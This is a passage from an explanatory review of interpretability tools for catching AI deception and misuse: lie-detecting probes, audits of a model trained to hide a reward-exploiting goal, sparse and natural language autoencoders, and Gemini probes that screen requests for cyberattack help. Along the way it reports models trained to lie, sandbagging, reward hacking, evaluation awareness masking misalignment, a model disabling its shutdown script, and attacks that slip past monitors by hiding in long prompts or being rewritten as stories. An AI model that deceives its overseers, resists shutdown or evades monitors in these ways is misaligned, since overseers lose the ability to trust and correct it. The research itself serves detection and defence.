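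The 1% false-alarm rate also holds only for conversations like the ones used to set the threshold. Natarajan and colleagues report that follow-up work found such probes often flagging fiction and role-play, so a service used for writing stories would see more false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, setting the threshold to flag 1% of the honest answers in the same dataset as the lies. At that threshold, the most lies any of their six detectors caught on any of four models was 47%.

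### Lies that probes rank backwards

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on many kinds of lie. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open models. It labels lies using the practical definition of belief given earlier, which is what a model consistently says when it isn't under pressure. On most of the datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs did little better than guessing at the 1% threshold.

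In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. Al Zami and colleagues recount that the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it ranked honest answers above lies 88% of the time. Even a probe with a high AUROC can miss every lie at a given threshold. A probe trained in the same way on the model's middle layer reached 0.936 but caught none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold.

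Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, examined whether using a deeper layer, a more flexible probe or training on more varied lies would improve lie detection. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights, at 20% and 66% of its depth. The last column gives results for probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

| The lie | Linear probe, 20% depth | Linear probe, 66% depth | Probe trained on the same dataset, 20% and 66% |
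|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Denies knowing a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

Probing the deeper layer improved detection of some lies and worsened detection of others. A probe that also multiplies pairs of activation values averaged 0.42, below the linear probe's 0.47. Reversing the linear probe would raise its score on the hazardous questions from 0.13 to 0.87 but lower its score on the persuasion game from 0.84 to 0.16, and without labels nobody could know whether to reverse it.

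The last column shows that the activations usually contain information that separates lies from honest answers. This information may not represent dishonesty, because a probe trained on one dataset can also use that dataset's topics and phrasing.

Some of the low scores may reflect errors in the benchmark. Cooney and colleagues used a model trained not to refuse requests to check the answers marked as correct in the third dataset, using the samples from Llama 3.3 70B. Its results conflicted with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers.

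Still, other tests found the same pattern. EleutherAI entered a lie-detection competition in July 2026, then ran five of its linear probes on a wide range of datasets. Every probe did very well on some datasets and ranked lies below honest answers on at least one other. Fine-tuned detectors had a similar problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) retrained a 27-billion-parameter model to report whether it had lied. Its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in its training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Training on one kind of lie about lacking an ability helped the model report deliberate underperformance at chess, which also involves pretending to be unable. Training on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie.

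### One detector or several

Natarajan and colleagues concluded that people should stop looking for a universal deception detector. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual sentences, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the sentences and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

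They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Apollo's original instructions | 0.689 |
| The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 |
| The best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The single probe gained 0.032 and the matched probes gained 0.108. The larger gain is an upper bound because the researchers used the test results to choose the best match. When they instead chose a probe using half of a dataset, it was the best probe on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases. Matching therefore helps, but someone has to know what kind of deception to expect. Even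 the matched probes were weak on some datasets, such as sandbagging, where the AUROC rose from 0.518 to 0.657.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to make a single probe generalize better by restricting which parts of the model's activations it could use. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three of Apollo's other datasets. The AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it concealed the trading in a report, and 0.606 for sandbagging.

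They applied principal component analysis to the role-playing activations and kept the first 100 components. Using labels from the test datasets, they then found sets of 8 to 15 components on which a probe trained only on role-play did nearly as well as one trained on the test data. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that transferred.

To find good components without test labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe what each one seemed to capture and rate how well it would carry over to new situations. A probe limited to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the best set from the search. On sandbagging it reached 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. They did not intervene on these components, so the descriptions remain guesses.

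### Intent, instruction, persona or wording

Natarajan and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the probes detect an *intent* to deceive. Both halves of a training pair contain the same factual sentence, and changing its subject hardly matters, while changing the instruction matters a great deal.

The same evidence fits a simpler explanation. The training labels record which instruction the model received, so the probe may detect an instruction to be dishonest. Apollo's insider-trading result counts against this, because nobody instructs the model to lie in that scenario. But the result seems fragile. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on the same kind of instruction pairs at the middle layer of the same model, and on the insider-trading data in Liars' Bench it ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

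In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully. The probe trained on the original instructions flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. The original probe may have been responding to a mismatch between the answer and the role, much as the lie detectors in von Klinski and colleagues' bracket test tracked the instructions instead of the truth.

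A third possibility is that the probes detect a persona, since the training instructions tell the model to pretend to be a certain kind of person. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive and honest characters and subtracted the average activation of the honest ones from that of the deceptive ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, the resulting direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, against 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It also did better on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it scored 0.453 against 0.559. Adding the direction to Llama's activations cut the rate at which the model disclosed a fact it had reason to hide from 0.48 to 0.20, while adding two random directions had no such effect. This is some evidence that the direction affects the model's behavior, though it rests on 27 scenarios and a single AI reader. The steered answers also sounded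 like the deceptive characters, which suggests that part of the effect is a change of speaking style.

If the probes do detect personas, the ownership problem comes up again. A model that plays a character with sincere false beliefs says false things, but it isn't clear that anyone is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on falsehoods that models wrote in such roles, and listed role-play among the situations where the probes failed.

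The fourth candidate is *wording*. In the Llama data on hazardous questions, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were. A rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge, without using activations, reaches an AUROC of 0.916. One of the persona directions detected denials whether or not they were true, flagging 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

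To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. Three persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, below the 0.733 at which the top few percent of random directions began. They then built a *knowledge direction* from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, barely beat the random directions on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies.

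Even when every reply is identical, the question can hint at whether the reply is false. EleutherAI's team paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, one model's apology for not knowing the answer. The model reliably got half of the questions right, so for those the apology was false. Three other models, reading only the text, separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether one of these judges could answer the question itself predicted this better, at about 0.82. Models learn from much the same text, so if one can answer a question, another probably can too. The knowledge direction may likewise be picking out easy questions. That would be enough to detect false denials about trivia, but it wouldn't help with a fact that only the suspect model has, such as its own hidden goal.

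### Models trained to lie

When a model is prompted to lie, its activations also carry traces of the prompt. Cooney and colleagues therefore wanted models that lie because of their training, but they found that existing ones might not be lying. For example, a model trained to deny knowing a user's gender may have learned only to give that reply. Across seven families of such models, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

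They trained 13 new models from two Qwen models with 27 billion weights. To check that the models held the hidden beliefs, they discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. One model used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. The table compares two probes on these models and on prompted lies. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The "did you lie" probe reads the activation at the model's answer to that question.

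| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Both probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the 1% threshold was no longer useful. Apollo's method also failed when the researchers prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, so this kind of lie was a problem for it even without training. The "did you lie" probe worked well on the prompted version, so training seems to explain its decline. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

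The best evidence for probes comes from a newer paper, *Telling FIBS*, in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, about half of them containing a falsehood. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model is speaking. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens. They added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for one reply from its score for the other, which removes anything the two scores share.

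They then tested two models that denied having a particular hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully. The probe separated the denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold set in advance, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Any fixed difference between two separately trained models could produce a high AUROC, but it would be unlikely to put their scores on the correct sides of a threshold chosen beforehand. In another test, probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

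The probes also detected agents that were secretly pursuing a side task, with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. More training data improved the results. Hopkins and colleagues had found that adding more kinds of lie didn't help, but they retrained a smaller model on fewer kinds, and it isn't clear which difference mattered. A false-alarm rate of 3% would produce about 3,000 false alarms in the earlier example of 100,000 conversations.

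In all of these experiments, people had prompted or trained the models to misbehave. Training a model against a probe may also make the probe unreliable, because the model can learn to deceive in ways that the probe misses.

### Controls borrowed and controls missing

Language researchers had three standard ways to check how much of a probe's score came from something other than the property being probed: random labels, text-only baselines and untrained networks. Of these, deception researchers have used text-only baselines most. Al Zami and colleagues' test for denials is one example. They also found that a classifier given only the text could tell their answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time. EleutherAI's detector that used only the conversation scored 0.926 on the competition's validation data, close to the 0.945 of the version with access to activations. Hollinsworth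 and colleagues compared their probes with text monitors and balanced the training data for length.

The closest tests to an untrained-network control are Anthropic's on Claude 2 and a similar one by Al Zami and colleagues, who took transcripts from a model fine-tuned to lie and ran them through the original model. Both tests remove only the planted behavior and keep the rest of the training, so they show whether a probe depends on that behavior, but not how it would score on an untrained network. Both groups also compared their probes with 1,000 random directions.

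Yoo and Skapars cite Hewitt and Liang's control tasks but compare sets of components instead of real and random labels. Leaving out the random-label comparison matters less here than it would for grammar probes. A probe that had memorized its training labels would probably fail on a different kind of lie, so good transfer is evidence against memorization. But a probe could also transfer by detecting a clue that both kinds of lie share, such as a denial or a deceptive character's manner, and only comparisons that hold the clue fixed can rule that out.

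Deception probes tested the transfer assumption most directly. They often failed to transfer, although probes trained on much larger and more varied data did far better. The matched denials and role-play tests cast doubt on the identity and ownership assumptions, because several probes responded to wording or to a character instead of a lie. There was little evidence for the use assumption, and it came mainly from one small steering experiment.

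## Audits of hidden goals and monitors in live use

The researchers who tested deception probes knew what each model was hiding, because they had prompted or trained it to lie. People who examine a new model before its release don't know whether it is hiding anything. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic simulated this problem with a game. Some researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and others, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it.

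### A goal planted with invented documents

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) reused this model and described how it was made. It was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden goal was to do whatever it believed a *reward model* would score highly. A reward model is a network that grades another model's answers during training, and its grades can be systematically wrong.

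The researchers planted the goal in two stages. They first added invented documents to the model's pretraining text. These described a supposed University of Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

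An auditor who talks to this model may notice odd habits, such as putting chocolate where it doesn't belong. To win, the auditor has to find the common cause of these habits, which is that the model has learned about errors in reward models and exploits them.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier rounds of the game depended on access to the model's training data. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, had done well in the game, and took this as a sign that tasks where interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than people had thought. Another team's AI agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked as a complicated way of searching the training data.

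### Sparse autoencoders and two checks on them

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that splits an activation into a few parts, each of which ideally corresponds to one feature. It relies on superposition, and one common design computes

f = TopK(Wh + b)

ĥ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each number in f is a *latent*, and each vᵢ is a learned direction. TopK keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W, b and the directions until ĥ is close to the original activation h. With 64 latents for every number in the activation, an activation of 512 numbers has 32,768 latents. If k is 32, about one latent in a thousand is active at a time.

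A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so it might reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for. Belinkov had pointed out that a probe can't do this. Someone still has to work out what each latent means. Usually a language model reads passages in which the latent is active and writes a description.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these latents help with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe limited to a few meaningful latents to ignore accidental features of its training data, and therefore to handle new kinds of request better than a *dense* probe, an ordinary linear probe that can use every number in the activation.

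They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts included *jailbreaks*, text meant to get around a model's safety training, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The dense probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used one latent couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 latents could, but it was clearly worse than the dense probe on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of h. It too did worse on the new prompts than the original dense probe, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

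The autoencoders did help to clean the data. Smith and colleagues used the latents to find that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the dense probe by preventing it from learning the formatting. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could detect such problems about as well.

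Marks objected that the experiment tested the idea that a classifier generalizes better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts, rather than really testing sparse autoencoders. In Marks's view, even a perfect autoencoder might not yield probes that generalize better. The objection is fair, but the probe trained on ĥ used every number available to it and still lost accuracy, so the autoencoders had a defect of their own.

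In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated Zhang and Bowman's control, a network with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on randomized copies of those models. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then judged, from the description alone, whether the words marked in a passage were the ones where the latent was active.

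In the larger models, random networks scored close to trained ones. Their scores fell to near chance only in a version that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. Latents in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. A description such as "active on the word *dog*" is easy to write and check, and it can fit a latent in a random network because the network passes on the identity of its input words. In trained networks, latents became less tied to particular words at later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference because they measured how easy a latent was to describe, not whether training had produced it.

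Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They trace the random baseline to research on saliency maps, which explain image classifiers, and cite neither Zhang and Bowman nor Hewitt and Liang. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a test on artificial data with known features, in which three of four leading autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

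### Turning activations into text

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) replaces the list of latents with a written description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one from two copies of the model under study, called the *verbalizer* and the *reconstructor*. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run some text through the original model and record an activation h.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and have the verbalizer write a description of up to about 500 tokens.
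3. Give the description, and nothing else, to the reconstructor, which produces an activation ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖², and make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to a small error.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If these are 0.15 and 0.5, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

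Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the hidden goal. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented documents, and gave both to an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA found the hidden goal 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any training data. Auditors without one found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases of reward models.

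This is a real improvement, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not their cause. NLAs didn't help auditors who could search only the pretraining text, because those auditors could find the invented documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". Part of the advantage may come from the grading. The researchers had changed the rules to credit evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it. The change is reasonable, but it favors the tool that supplies such evidence.

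### Whether the text is faithful

Training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation, but it doesn't directly reward truth or even readability. In early experiments, some NLAs began writing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude Opus 4.5 received only the text, not the activations, and was instructed to infer what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. Training on these guesses was enough for a score of 0.3 to 0.4, so about half of the final score can be reached with plausible accounts of the passage. The descriptions also get their natural tone from this stage, so their plausibility is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

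The two copies might have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements. One, written for a poem about a carrot, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Another named a particular Korean chronicle that the passage, which was about Korean historical records, never mentioned. Such false details can remain after training because they still point the reconstructor toward the right topic. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. The rate of false claims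 stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers advise readers to trust general themes and claims that recur across neighboring words.

Readers can check claims about the passage against the passage itself, but the evidence for claims about what the model is planning or suspects is indirect. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions indicated that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description, using "mouse" as the new rhyme. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse."

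The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, even though the edit didn't name a number. However, the model's behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

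The researchers also tested whether NLAs detect *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. For each conversation, they generated descriptions at 50 random points in the model's response and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned a test. On a test of destructive actions during coding, they counted the model as aware in 16% of conversations, although it never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary use of Claude. The figures rose when the researchers steered the model toward evaluation awareness, and tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic.

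The percentages mean little on their own. If a single description wrongly mentioned a test once in 1,000 times, 50 independent descriptions would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only for comparisons. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the measure showed less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed, because the 50 points described often missed the relevant sentences.

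In the most convincing case, the descriptions led researchers to a previously unknown error in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found such training data.

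The audit result is harder to interpret, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the planted goal. It had already learned about the invented Oxford paper, so it might mention the paper from memory even if the activation didn't contain it. Hewitt and Liang found this presence problem in large probes, and here the probe is a whole language model. There is some evidence against this explanation, since an NLA trained on a later layer of the same model didn't mention reward models, while a verbalizer relying on memory could have mentioned them at any layer. A stronger test would give the verbalizer activations from a model that had never seen the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared training on correct and randomized descriptions, much as Hewitt and Liang compared real and random labels, but only to choose how strongly to insert the activation.

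NLAs are also expensive. Because they write hundreds of tokens for each activation, nobody can run them on every word of live traffic.

### Probes that screen requests to Gemini

Linear probes need little enough computation for that job because the model has already computed the activations they use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It credits Alain and Bengio with introducing linear probes, although Köhn, as well as Gupta and colleagues, had trained linear classifiers on word vectors a year earlier.

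A probe gives every token a score, and the designers have to decide how to combine them. The simplest method is to average the scores. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5, which is clearly suspicious. If the user hides the same request in 900,000 tokens of computer code, the average is about −1.

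Taking the highest token score instead would find the request but cause false alarms on long prompts. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one. The *rolling attention probe* is a compromise that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and takes the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and keeps the rest of a long prompt from diluting a short request.

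The table gives error rates for several detectors. The probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations, except where noted. The weighted error combines all the tests and counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary requests | False alarms, long ordinary requests | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, many turns | Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | Weighted error |
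|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 2.64% |
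| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 2.04% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts. The probe that used the highest moving average caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling design came close to that result without training on long prompts.

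The rolling probe is the clearest example of a probe that transfers because its designers understood why earlier ones had failed. But it doesn't transfer to changes they hadn't designed for. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 21%. The designers say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defense.

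Google DeepMind's solution is to let the probe decide the clear cases and have the language model judge only the rest. Sending 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlap. A combination of the two could also beat the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes against misuse in the public version of Gemini.

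### Probes for reward hacking

The Gemini researchers also searched for better attack prompts with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Some of its prompts were so long that they crashed the server, and they scored well because the scoring rule counted a missing response as a success. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

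*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes for reward hacking in AI agents. Goodfire examined three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. It defines reward hacking broadly. Its examples include copying a remembered solution, which is cheating, but also recognizing an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which an honest agent might do.

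The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from simple, artificial code examples. They report that the resulting probes generalize well beyond these examples and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning.

To check what the direction represents, they searched internet text for the passages that activate it most. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another about a program that cheated by hiding information in images. Neither resembles the training examples, so the direction isn't only about code. But these passages only describe cheating, so a probe might raise an alarm when an agent reads or writes about reward hacking. Zou and colleagues' honesty detector had the same problem with phrases about lying.

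False alarms matter less when detecting reward hacking, which can be common, than when searching for rare deception. Suppose half of all attempts involve reward hacking, and a probe catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. About 89% of its alarms would then be correct. One use Goodfire proposes for such a probe is finding faulty training tasks that reward cheating, so that developers can repair them.

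### Why a monitor can do without the use assumption

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations instead of causal variables. This limitation matters for explaining a model's behavior, but a monitor only has to predict which requests or actions are harmful. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encode information they don't need for their task, and such information is as useful to a monitor as any other. Marks concludes that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability.

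A monitor needs the presence assumption, because a probe can't find a harmful request that left no trace in the activations. The transfer assumption matters even more, because live traffic always differs from training data. The identity assumption matters mainly because it affects transfer. A probe that detected brackets would have worked on the prompts that Smith and colleagues started with, but failed once the formatting changed.

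The use assumption matters again if someone tries to defeat the monitor. If a model doesn't rely on the information a probe detects, further training or a clever prompt could remove that information with little loss of ability. Information the model needs to carry out the harmful act should be harder to remove. Goodfire's claim that models "know" they are cheating also requires the use and ownership assumptions, but its alarm doesn't.

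### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic now expect

After the results on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the same DeepMind group wrote that its earlier hope of reverse-engineering networks almost completely was far out of reach. The group recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. It thinks its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders went slowly because it measured reconstruction error when nobody could say how low that error had to be for the method to be useful.

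In one of the group's examples, a model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Researchers read its written reasoning and reworded the prompt, and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. They didn't need to look at its activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives an example from Anthropic where activations did help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognized them. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders didn't improve on this simple vector.

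A commenter on the post objected that this way of choosing problems discourages the curiosity behind most important discoveries. The group concedes that it may be giving up some breakthroughs, and some of its members disagree about the balance. It argues that interpretability already has more than enough curiosity-driven work.

Anthropic's researchers share much of this practical outlook but expect more from reading a model's internals. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include NLAs in future checks before release. In their most ambitious vision, researchers would study networks mainly through models that translate between activations and text, and these models could even predict the results of experiments without running them. According to the DeepMind group, the Anthropic team behind the Sonnet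 4.5 work also uses measurable tasks mostly to confirm findings, not to guide the search for them.

The two laboratories therefore differ mainly about discovery. DeepMind's group accepts that unsupervised tools can find things nobody was looking for, but prefers a purpose-built dataset and a simple probe once the question is clear. NLAs are built on the expectation that many of the important questions will not be clear in advance. The Russian-language error supports that expectation, but the low success rate in the audit shows that the method still needs much improvement.

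In the most practical test of the transfer assumption, a probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, while a redesigned probe missed 3%. Results from random networks weakened the case for the presence assumption for sparse autoencoders, and the assumption remains uncertain for NLAs because the verbalizer shares the model's memories. Experiments with edited descriptions gave some support to the use assumption. The evidence for the ownership assumption is still indirect, because nobody can check a description of a model's beliefs against the beliefs themselves.
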